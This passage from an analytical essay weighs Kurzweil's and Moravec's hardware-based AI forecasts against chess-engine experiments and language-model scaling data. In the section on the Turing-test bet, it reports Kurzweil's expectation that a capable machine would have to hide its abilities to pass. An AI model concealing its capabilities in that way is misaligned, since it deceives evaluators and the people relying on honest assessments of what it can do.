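| 10²⁰ cps in the early 2030s | 10⁶ | 12 to 15 years | 7.2 to 9.0 months |
| 10¹⁹ cps in 2030 | 10⁷ | 15 years | 7.7 months |
| 10¹⁷ cps in 2026 (fitted formula) | 10⁹ | 23 years, to 2049 | 9.1 months |

Of these, only the fitted formula comes from historical data, and it gives dates later than the mid-2040s. The appendix puts 10²⁶ cps for $1,000 at about 2049. Under the formula, computing per dollar would still take about eight months to double in 2045, and would not double every six months until the 2070s.

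Hardware has also fallen behind the formula. The rough estimate made for Moravec's forecast suggests that $1,000 buys about 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2026. That would be a thousandth of what the formula gives for this year, and a hundredth of the 10¹⁶ cps that Kurzweil expected for about $1,000 by 2020. Moravec's forecast fared better because it required only a hundredth as much computing power.

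### Why a billion times?

Kurzweil calculated that machines would match humanity's total computing power in the early 2030s. He considered this too small an expansion of intelligence to count as the singularity, which he placed at the point where machines have a billion times humanity's computing power. AI Impacts finds no reason for that number. It might work as an upper bound, because something disruptive should surely have happened by then, but Kurzweil doesn't explain why the events of the early 2030s would not be profoundly disruptive.

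If computing doubles every year, each factor of a thousand takes ten years, so raising the threshold from parity to a billion times parity postpones the singularity by thirty years. Other gaps that AI Impacts points out in Kurzweil's argument matter less. For example, he compares the hardware produced in one year with all living brains, when he should count all the hardware in use. But if production doubles every year, the machines built in earlier years total no more than the latest year's output, so the correction moves the date by a year at most.

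Kurzweil also describes the singularity without a threshold of computing power. In the questions and answers, he expects machines to gain access to their own design and improve it in ever faster cycles, until people without enhancements can no longer follow. This argument from self-improvement resembles Good's. The hardware calculation doesn't show how long a redesign cycle takes, or whether each cycle makes the next one easier. Machines that reach the human level in 2029 could leave people behind long before 2045 if the cycles are quick, but if each redesign needs years of experiments, a billionfold surplus of hardware might not be enough.

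Kurzweil also argued that machines would pass the human level as soon as they reached it. A person who learns French can't copy the skill into someone else's head, but a computer can share what it has learned with billions of others. His example was a speech recogniser that his team had trained for years and that anyone could then download in seconds. Computers also have faster circuits and more accurate memories. AI Impacts objects that an advantage in some respects doesn't make a machine better overall. That objection is fair against any particular machine, but the ability to copy skills is a real difference from people, and it doesn't depend on when hardware reaches some level.

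### Software from the brain

Kurzweil rejected the hardware-alone claim. In 2001 and again in the book, he called enough computing power "necessary but not sufficient", and the book describes the software of intelligence as "even more critical". His dates depend on the hardware-pacing claim, and he expected neuroscience to provide the software in time.

The plan was to scan the brain, work out what each region does, and write programs that do the same. The book reports that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, databases of scans and models were doubling about as fast, and working models followed soon after the data. The best example in the 2001 essay was Lloyd Watts's model of part of the human auditory system, which ran in real time and could locate and identify sounds. By 2005 Kurzweil counted models or simulations of a couple of dozen brain regions. He thought it conservative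 to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He proposed getting the finest detail from billions of robots the size of blood cells, which would travel through the brain's capillaries and scan every connection from close up. He expected this technology by about 2030.

AI Impacts noted that this argument doesn't give a date. Scans and databases are inputs to understanding, and even if they double every year, we can't predict when understanding will be complete without knowing how much of it is needed. Kurzweil did try to put an upper limit on the size of the task. The human genome holds about a billion bytes, or roughly 100 million without the repetition, so he reasoned that the brain's initial design can't be longer than that. The rest of its complexity must come from repeated patterns and from experience. This limits the length of the description, but even a short description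 can take a very long time to find. The genome also works only inside living cells, whose chemistry does much of the building and isn't encoded in those 100 million bytes.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked this part of the forecast in the 2011 *MIT Technology Review* article *The Singularity Isn't Near*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out their argument step by step. Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045.

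Their main reason was a "complexity brake", meaning that progress slows as scientists learn more about a system like the brain, because each new level turns out to be more complicated. They added that neuroscience advances irregularly, through discoveries such as the brain's ability to rewire itself, and shows no sign of speeding up exponentially. Duplicating a brain doesn't avoid the problem, because even a perfect scan is useless without knowing how the scanned parts behave. They expected the brake to slow AI research as well.

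Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book and had cited only the 2001 essay. That essay already contained a partial answer, since the genome argument implies that the brain's complexity can't keep deepening forever. Kurzweil had also addressed the point about irregular discoveries in the 2005 questions and answers, by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very reliably. Kurzweil thought that unpredictable projects similarly add up to a smooth trend.

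The comparison works for computing per dollar, where hundreds of improvements by many firms average out. It is weaker for software that may depend on a few missing ideas. If everything has to wait for one discovery, the success of other projects doesn't make up for the delay.

In 2015, AI Impacts considered the dispute unresolved because Allen and Greaves had no measure of progress either. Saying that progress is slow and that there is far to go doesn't settle whether the goal will be reached by 2045.

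Language models have since provided much better evidence, because nobody built them by reverse-engineering a brain. Allen and Greaves were right about neuroscience. There were still no effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and the systems that now come closest to fulfilling Kurzweil's software forecast did not come from the route he had based it on. But Allen and Greaves were too pessimistic about building AI from scratch. Kurzweil gives an example of similar pessimism in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an expert on AI and the brain at MIT, said that describing the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research, which he expected to take at least two decades. The next month, Google presented a program that could do it. Kurzweil picked the example because it supports his case, but Poggio was better placed to judge than most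 people.

Kurzweil and his critics had both assumed that engineers need to understand intelligence before they can build it, which turned out to be false for these systems. Kurzweil drops the assumption in the 2024 book. He says one of the main advantages of neural networks is that they let people solve problems "without understanding them", though people then often don't know how a program reached its answer. He also describes a complexity brake of his own, for programs made of hand-written rules. With n rules there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations in which something can go wrong, which is 31 for five rules and 1,023 for ten. At some point, a new rule that fixes one mistake tends to cause more than one other. This brake applies where people have to understand and write every part, and learning from data was a way around it.

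The history of neural networks fits the claim that hardware sets the pace of AI progress better than brain scanning does. In 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, inventor of the Perceptron, an early neural network, told Kurzweil that adding more layers would fix its failures. Kurzweil writes that many-layered networks needed more computing power and data than was practical until the mid-2010s. By his figures, computing per dollar increased 2.8-billion-fold between 1969 and 2016. Like Moravec, he draws a comparison with early flying machines.

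However, according to the same account, *Perceptrons* (1969), a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, ended most funding for neural networks for decades. If so, researchers' choices delayed the software too, and we can't tell from a curve of computing per dollar how much of the delay came from those choices and how much from waiting for hardware. Kurzweil himself credits algorithmic innovations and large datasets, alongside computing, for the recent breakthroughs.

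### Exponentials that become S-curves

Another objection concerns the hardware curve itself. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, argued that growth that looks exponential is usually the early part of an S-curve, which flattens as it nears a limit. In the standard S-curve, a quantity x with a ceiling L grows at the proportional rate k(1 − x/L). When x is three doublings below its ceiling, this rate is still 87.5% of what it was at the start. A long run of steady doublings is therefore poor evidence that the ceiling is far away.

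Kurzweil had accepted this for single technologies in the 2001 essay. He wrote that each technology follows an S-curve and that another takes over when it is exhausted, so the successive S-curves together produce continuing exponential growth. By his account, this had already happened at least four times. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to follow. He thought the physical limits of computing were more than a century away.

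The trend has survived four changes of technology, so the end of one technology need not end it, but the next may not be ready when it is needed. Reaching Kurzweil's mid-2040s figure of 10²⁶ cps for $1,000 would also take a very powerful successor. He estimated in 2005 that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would have about a hundred million times the power of a brain, or 10²⁴ cps. At that density, $1,000 would have to buy a hundred cubic inches, more than a litre and a half. Nobody makes such circuits today, and AI chips are still silicon.

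Computing per dollar hasn't flattened so far, so Modis's objection remains a warning about what could happen before 2045. But the acceleration that Kurzweil predicted hasn't appeared either, which counts against his double exponential.

### What changed in 2024

*The Singularity is Nearer* keeps both dates, 2029 and 2045, and Kurzweil writes that the world is on schedule. The new graph of computing per dollar runs from 1939 to 2023 and is a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means simple exponential growth. Kurzweil now gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, up from the one year he gave in 2001 and 2005. He reports that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as when the 2005 book came out, whereas his old formula predicts a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. If computing per dollar doubled every sixteen months from its 2026 level, $1,000 would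 not buy 10²⁶ cps until about 2079.

Kurzweil has also changed what he means by the singularity. In 2005 he meant the year when new machines would have a billion times the power of all human intelligence. By 2024 he meant the time when people, with their brains connected to computers in the cloud, expand their own minds "many millions-fold". Expanding a 10¹⁶ cps brain a millionfold takes 10²² cps per person. That is far easier to reach than 10²⁶ cps for the same money, but with a sixteen-month doubling time, $1,000 would not buy it until around 2061. Neither version of the 2045 date follows from the growth rate in the book.

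His later statements still rest on the curve. A profile in the NZ Herald describes him showing a chart of 85 years of growth in computing per dollar as the reason the singularity was only 20 years away. *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his statements from 2022 to 2025, includes a talk in which he says that computing per dollar has grown by a factor of 75 quadrillion since 1939, and that he used this data in 1999 to predict human-level AI by 2029. That growth is 56 doublings, or one every 18 months over 85 years. He adds that multiplying the hardware gain by the software gain can bring the total improvement to millions of quadrillions. Those figures imply that software contributed a further factor of at least 13,000, or close to 14 doublings, which the formula behind his original dates did not include.

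### How accurate have his predictions been?

The article *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* reports that Kurzweil claims 86% of the 147 predictions he has made since the 1990s were correct. He scored them himself, and the figure depends heavily on how the grader treats a device that exists only in a laboratory, a prediction that came true a year late, or one that was half right.

Six forecasts from the 2001 essay and the 2005 questions and answers, all of them steps on the way to 2045, show how much room this leaves:

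| Forecast | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer reaches 10¹⁶ cps | Around 2010 | Japan's K computer did in 2011 |
| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ cps | 2020 | About 10¹⁴ in 2026 |
| Computers read and understand documents on their own | 2010s | Language models were doing much of this by about 2020 |
| Moore's law ends and three-dimensional circuits take over | By 2019 | Manufacturers stack memory chips, but processors are still mostly flat silicon |
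| Effective models of the whole brain | Mid-2020s | Not achieved |
| Biotechnology overcomes most major diseases and dramatically slows ageing | 2010s | Not achieved |

A lenient grader might pass three of the six, and one who requires the exact event by the stated date might pass none. Kurzweil's predictions about what computers would do were more accurate than those about biology, though the law of accelerating returns was supposed to apply to both. Even a high overall score would be weak evidence for his 2045 forecast if most of the successes were forecasts about consumer devices a few years ahead.

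The 2029 forecast has clearer rules. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by then a computer will pass a Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart. They agreed on conditions that Kurzweil calls much harder than other versions of the test. His date was once an outlier. In a 2018 survey of AI experts, the combined forecast for human-level AI was around 2060, but by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029, and it later went as low as 2026. Kurzweil expects that a machine able to pass will already be far beyond people in most fields and will have to hide it, since solving any mathematical problem instantly would show that it isn't human.

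## Computer chess: gains from faster machines and gains from better programs

In most areas of AI, programs and computers improved together, so it is hard to tell what faster computers would have achieved alone. Chess comes closer to a controlled experiment because researchers can run old programs on new computers and new programs at the speed of old computers, then compare how well they all play on a single scale.

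That scale is the Elo rating, which converts a difference in rating into an expected result. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, counting a draw as half a win,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. Katja Grace, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, puts a beginner at about 800, an average player at 1500 and professional level at 2200. Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in 2014, and the best program on the Swedish computer chess list stood at 3558 in July 2020. Programs now earn their ratings mostly against other programs, so comparisons with human ratings are approximate.

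### Why each doubling of speed adds a few dozen points

A chess program tries out moves, replies and replies to those, then scores the positions it reaches. If each player always had ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead (counting both sides) would require scoring 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would require a million. Real programs skip lines that can't affect the choice. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, cites an estimate that a program needs six times the speed to search one level deeper. By that estimate, doubling the speed adds log 2 / log 6, or about 0.39 of a level.

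In the 1970s the designer of the chess machine Belle measured the effect of search depth by playing versions of Belle that differed only in depth against each other. Between ratings of 1400 and 2000, each extra level of search added about 200 points, which works out to 77 points per doubling of speed. Above 2000 the gain shrank.

Suppose each doubling of computer speed adds g points to a program's rating, and speed doubles every T years. The rating then rises linearly, by g/T points a year. If g shrinks as programs get stronger, the rise slows, even though computing power is still growing exponentially.

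### Did Deep Blue confirm Moravec's estimate?

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second, and Moravec estimated that an ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. That makes 3.2 trillion instructions per second, or about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the whole brain. On any other task, Deep Blue had only about 1,000 MIPS. The match supports his brain estimate only if Kasparov applied his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which Moravec thought plausible.

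But Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. He got 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's computing power by his estimate for the brain, so the figures were bound to agree. With his 1988 estimate of 10 million MIPS for the brain, the same match would have implied an efficiency of about a third, and with Sandberg's 10 billion, about 1/3,000. Nobody knows enough about how grandmasters think to rule out either. At most, the match could have counted against an estimate below 3 million MIPS, and only if Deep Blue used its computing power as well as Kasparov used his brain.

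Playing at Kasparov's level clearly didn't require as much computing as Deep Blue used. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, estimated that Kasparov searched two positions a second, so he must have been doing something very different from Deep Blue. Later programs also needed far less computing to reach his level. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, limited how many positions Stockfish 8 could search. Stockfish 8 was one of the strongest programs of its time. By matching its speed to old benchmarks, Hippke estimated that it would have played at Kasparov's level with 68 MIPS, about what a desktop computer with a 486 processor offered in 1994.

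That is less than a forty-thousandth of Moravec's figure for Deep Blue. By his reasoning, Kasparov's efficiency would now have to be about one part in 1.5 million. Hippke later repeated the work with measured Stockfish speeds and moved the date from 1994 to about 1997, but the machine was still an ordinary home computer. How well a machine plays chess is therefore weak evidence of how much computing the brain does.

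Deep Blue's designers didn't rely on speed alone. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, called speed "secondary" though still important. Each Deep Blue chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Hsu thought a new design could reach 30 million, and that one such chip might let a desktop computer beat the world champion.

### What the historical record can show

Grace found that chess programs had gained around 50 rating points a year over four decades, and judged that hardware was responsible for about half of this, though the estimates were very noisy. Earlier writers had credited hardware with all the progress between 1978 and 1989. Grace found this implausible because it would mean that software barely improved for eleven years, whereas a 2006 version of the program Rybka rated about 200 points below a later version on equal hardware.

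Ratings lists often can't show whether progress came from faster machines or better programs. The Swedish list plays programs against one another on standard hardware, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. All its progress between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump around the end of 2008, when the organisers moved to faster computers just as a much stronger version of Rybka took the lead. The average program gained 120 points from the new machines, which had twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Grace subtracted the gains that other tests suggested for the cores and the operating system, which left only 0 to 30 points for the doubling of speed. Chess programmers usually assumed a doubling was worth about 60.

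Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gave hardware a much larger role. They collected results for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and compared each program's rating with the number of positions it searched per second. They did similar calculations in four other fields:

| Field | Change with ten times the computing power | Variation that computing power accounts for |
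|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error falls by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85%, after removing the trend over time |

In each field, performance rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in computing. For chess, this works out to 73 rating points per doubling. The evidence is uneven, since the protein result uses only five data points and the oil result comes from only one of the four companies the study was meant to cover.

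The percentages also don't measure hardware's share of progress. Programs improved over the same years as computers, so comparing ratings with computing power counts software gains as hardware gains. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that computing power "implicitly" includes the algorithm changes needed to harness it.

They defend their causal reading by citing engineers' own tests. Before asking for a faster machine, for example, weather forecasters can run a model for two hours instead of one and see whether the forecast improves. Owners have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such machines. This is good evidence that more computing helps, but it doesn't show how much of the past improvement would have happened with the old programs.

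Some of the extra computing power came from using more processors. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. Chips had become about 100 times better, and AlphaGo used about 75 times as many processors. Counted in doublings, the added processors account for nearly half of the increase.

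### Swapping programs and machines

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a cleaner test that would separate three sources of progress: bigger computers, better software, and software that is better only because it suits bigger computers. He proposed slowing a new program down until it only matched an old one, then speeding the old one up until it matched the new one. If the new program were mainly an adaptation to big machines, the speedup would have to be much larger than the slowdown.

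Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much computing to match the new one. The new version matched the old one with about a thirtieth of the computing, though in a test of only ten games. Because the two ratios are similar, adaptation to bigger machines seems to have mattered little over those eight years.

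The older Rebel 6, a strong program from the mid-1990s, fared much worse when Hippke ran it against Stockfish 13 with equal time on a modern computer. Rebel lost 1,893 of 1,911 games and drew the other 18, which puts it about 941 rating points behind. Its estimated rating on the new machine was 2689, up from 2415 on a 1994 Pentium. Faster hardware therefore accounted for 274 points, or 23%, of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the modern computer, and software accounted for the other 77%.

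Hippke estimated that computing increased about 200-fold, which makes each doubling worth only 36 points. But at the post's settings of 1.5 million positions a second and about two seconds a move, the programs would have searched about 3 million positions per move, not the 17.5 million Hippke gives. The increase would then be closer to 35-fold, and each doubling would be worth about 53 points.

Diminishing returns explain some of the variation between these estimates. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) played Stockfish 8 against itself with half the thinking time, then halved the time again, twelve times in all:

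| Positions searched per move | Rating at the start and end | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million down to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | 24 points |
| 1.1 million down to 68,000 | 3205 to 2802 | 101 points |
| 68,000 down to 4,300 | 2802 to 1903 | 225 points |

Doubling a machine's speed adds a lot of playing strength when the machine is slow, but very little when it is already fast. The exact numbers are probably too high, because matches between versions of the same program exaggerate differences in strength, but the decline is clear. It begins at different speeds for different programs. Houdini 3, from 2013, kept gaining at least 70 rating points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8 had fallen below 70 by about 1 million. *The New Chess World Champion*, an essay from about 18 years after Deep Blue's victory, reports that the rule of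 thumb similarly fell from 50 points per doubling to about 30 within a decade.

### Ten years of faster hardware

The two Stockfish versions also allow an estimate of what hardware contributes at a fixed price. Hippke compared processors that cost less than about $1,000 in 2013 and 2021, and found that the newer one ran Stockfish about eight times as fast. That is three doublings in eight years. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computing closed 189 points of the 379-point gap, or 63 points per doubling. At the same rates, ten years would bring

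hardware: 3.75 doublings × 63 = 236 points

total: 379 × 10/8 = 474 points

software: 474 − 236 = 238 points

So hardware and software contributed about equally. Their combined gain is close to the 50 points a year that Grace found for earlier decades. The even split depends on which ratings are used, though. The two versions are 379 points apart in the independent ratings that Hippke used, but 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's own tests, which would reduce hardware's share to 30%.

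A program that moved to a machine ten years newer would score about 80% against itself on the old machine. This improvement requires neither a better program nor a bigger budget, so the hardware-alone claim is partly right for chess. But the improvement is neither rapid nor sudden. If computers had doubled in speed every 18 months, ten years would have added 420 rating points. For a program already searching as many positions as Stockfish 8 did at its fastest setting, the last 3.75 doublings added only about 88 points.

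The rise may look slow and steady only because Elo points are a logarithmic measure. At 63 points per doubling, the odds of winning double with every fourfold increase in speed. Measured by odds, exponential growth in computing does bring exponential growth in performance. Grace notes that, in general, progress that slows on one measure can accelerate on another. Still, neither measure shows a jump at some critical amount of computing, and Deep Blue's victory was not a jump in the underlying trend. The public mostly noticed the day a program beat the champion, but at 50 points a year, programs take about 14 years to go from professional level to the human record.

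The experiments used to improve chess programs give more support to the claim that hardware sets the pace of progress. Stockfish 8 could have run on a 1990s computer, but its developers relied on fast machines to find their improvements. They test changes to the code over thousands of quick games, which would have taken far longer on the computers of 1994. Moravec noted that AI programs were stuck at about 1 MIPS for decades, and that chess was the main exception because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. He attributed the rise of chess programs from novice to champion to a "handful of good ideas" and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore.

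Go is a stronger example. According to a commenter on Christiano's post, the neural-network program KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core, even when it examines only one line of play per move. Older programs couldn't reach that level on large clusters of computers. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the finished program, but training its network took modern hardware.

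### Why chess may be a poor guide

Chess probably exaggerates how much faster hardware improves an unchanged program, because a chess program can turn almost any extra speed into a deeper search. The rules are fixed, so the program can work out exactly what position any move will produce. A program that plans a business or treats a patient has no perfect model of what happens next, and looking further ahead with a bad model may only multiply its mistakes. Many other programs don't search at all. An old spelling checker, for example, finds the same errors on a new computer, only sooner.

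Chess also has an upper limit in perfect play, and strong programs draw many of their games, so extra computing has less room to improve their results. The shrinking gains at high speeds may partly reflect that limit, and returns may not diminish in the same way for tasks with more room for improvement.

People also tend to study fields where progress is easy to measure. Grace warned that such fields may improve faster than the abilities we care about, partly because developers try to improve whatever is measured. Another commenter on Christiano's post argued that chess has an unusually long and steady record because it improved through many small tricks, while in other fields one new method can make an impossible task easy. Christiano replied that machine learning is also largely an accumulation of small tricks, and that he knew of very few sudden breakthroughs on problems people already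 cared about.

The old-program experiments also only gave a fixed program more computation for choosing its moves. Rebel couldn't use the faster computer to retrain, as a learning program can, so we can't infer from its 274-point gain how much a learning system would gain.

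## Language models: how much of the progress came from hardware

A faster computer only lets an old chess program search deeper, whereas it can let a language model learn more. Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. With more compute, they can use the same recipe to train a model with more parameters on more text. The fair equivalent of moving an old chess program to a new machine is therefore to retrain a language model on a bigger computer using an unchanged recipe.

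### What extra compute does for a fixed recipe

Researchers measure how badly a model predicts text with a number called the loss, L. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, that relates the loss to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, because text is never fully predictable. A, B, α and β are constants. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer has to divide compute between a larger model and more text. If the developer divides it well, the loss above E falls roughly in proportion to C^(−p), where C is the training compute.

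Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent p of 0.093 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and they cite 0.154 from Hoffmann's work, which used different text. Halving the loss above E takes 2^(1/p) times as much compute, or about 1,700 times with the smaller exponent and 90 times with the larger one. If the price-performance of chips doubles every 1.7 years, a developer with a fixed budget would have to wait between 11 and 19 years to buy that much compute.

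### Dividing up the growth

Developers did not keep their budgets fixed. Epoch AI's growth rates for price-performance and training cost, together with a common estimate of 3-fold a year for algorithmic efficiency, give this division:

| | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.49× | 0.58 | 14% |
| Spending on training | 3.5× | 1.81 | 46% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3× | 1.58 | 40% |
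| Effective compute | about 16× | 3.97 | 100% |

The efficiency figure is by far the least certain. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, hardware's share would fall to 10%, and if it improved 1.5-fold a year, the share would rise to 19%.

The price-performance figure covers only 2023 to 2025, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, an improvement of 49% a year over nine years. If the same rate held from 2012 to 2023, price-performance improved about 80-fold, or six doublings. Over roughly that period, raw compute grew 10-million-fold (23 doublings) and algorithmic efficiency by an estimated 22,000-fold (14 doublings). On that assumption, cheaper computing accounts for about a sixth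 of the growth in effective compute since 2012. Kurzweil's 2045 date requires price-performance to improve far faster, doubling every five to nine months.

Most of the extra spending paid for more chips and longer training runs. In Epoch AI's breakdown of training compute, the number of chips accounts for 40% to 48% of the growth, depending on how many leading models the sample includes. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018. Faster chips account for the rest, roughly a fifth to a quarter, which is close to the 24% of physical compute growth that the table implies came from improved price-performance.

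Price-performance also depends on who is buying. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e provided 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Part of the gap is Nvidia's profit margin, which is included in the GB300's price, whereas Epoch prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. A buyer who could switch to the TPU at those prices would gain the equivalent of more than two years of the usual improvement without any advance in chip technology.

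### From GPT-4 to GPT-5 on a fixed budget

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after a training run of an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, the estimate is 4.6 × 10²⁶. The largest runs thus grew about 23-fold in 23 months. On a fixed budget, price-performance alone would have needed

ln 23 / ln 1.49 = 7.9 years

or between 6.2 and 10.2 years across Epoch's range of growth rates. In the 23 months that actually passed, cheaper chips would have supplied a gain of about 2.1-fold. Developers got the other 11-fold by paying for it.

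Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, make it possible to estimate what a fixed budget would have meant for ability. Models soon reach the top score on any one benchmark, so comparing an old model with a new one is difficult. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chose the values that best reproduce the actual scores through the S-shaped function

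score = σ(α(C − D))

where α describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year.

To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's LLaMA families. Each family used one training recipe, so compute was the main difference between its members. Capability rose with the logarithm of training compute F:

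C = k ln F + b

The average slope k was 0.168, while b stands for the quality of the software. Applying the annual growth rates to this equation gives

price-performance: 0.168 × ln 1.49 = 0.067 units a year

spending: 0.168 × ln 3.5 = 0.210 units a year

software: 0.297 units a year

The total is close to the measured 0.55 because the software term is whatever compute does not explain. Cheaper computing contributes 0.067 units a year, about 12% of the observed pace. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed almost 16 years to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or between 13 and 22 using the slopes of the individual families, but it took less than two and a half.

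These estimates in years are rough because each family has only four models and one number can't describe every ability. They still answer the question the chess experiments left open. A learning system does gain when a fixed budget buys more training, but the gain is far smaller than the progress people have seen.

### Measuring better software

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-ran 15 image-recognition programs and found that, by 2019, better algorithms had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark program from 2012, by a factor of 44. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, such results depend strongly on the choice of target. An easy target makes software look unimportant, because early programs could reach it with slightly more compute. If the target is hard, early programs may need an enormous amount of compute to reach it, so better software seems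 to explain nearly all the progress.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model instead. It starts from Hoffmann's scaling law and assumes that better methods have the same effect as enlarging the model and the dataset exponentially over time. In the paper's preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, equivalent to a 2.7-fold reduction each year (95% interval 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold).

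Anson Ho later acknowledged a serious problem with this model in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The model wrongly assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times lower. Laboratories with large computers may also have better methods, and it is hard to separate the two advantages statistically.

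The LLaMA comparison was partly an attempt to solve this problem by measuring the effect of compute while the recipe stays fixed. Dividing the yearly software gain by the slope gives exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold a year. But this result is very sensitive to the slope. The LLaMA 2 family gives about 4-fold and LLaMA 3.1 about 20-fold, because if compute helps less, more of the progress must come from software. Including statistical error, Ho and colleagues give a range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

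The highest estimate is for developers catching up with the leaders. For each score on a composite test, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) plots the models that reached it with the least training compute to date. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year for the median score and 60-fold a year in a weighted average across scores. MIRI forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

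A developer that is catching up can learn from models that already exist. In distillation, for example, it trains a small model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance while using about 3% as much training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. Rapid catch-up may therefore depend on someone else having already done a huge training run, and it doesn't show how much compute the first developer to reach a new level can save.

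OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. This comparison closely resembles running a new chess program at an old computer's speed. From the gap, Ho infers a software gain of between 2-fold and 5-fold a year. His best guess for all training, including the stages after a model has learned to predict text, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

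### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates assume that software provides the same multiplier on small and large computers. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by removing improvements from a small modern model, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute it needed. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. The individual savings multiplied to a 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because their effects partly overlapped.

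The older design was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, processes many tokens at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Suppose the loss above E is a × C^(−p) for the LSTM and b × C^(−q) for the Transformer, with q larger than p. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs

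(a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

times as much compute. This factor grows with C, so the same invention is worth more on a larger computer. Measured against one level of performance, the Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold, and against a harder one it was 29-fold.

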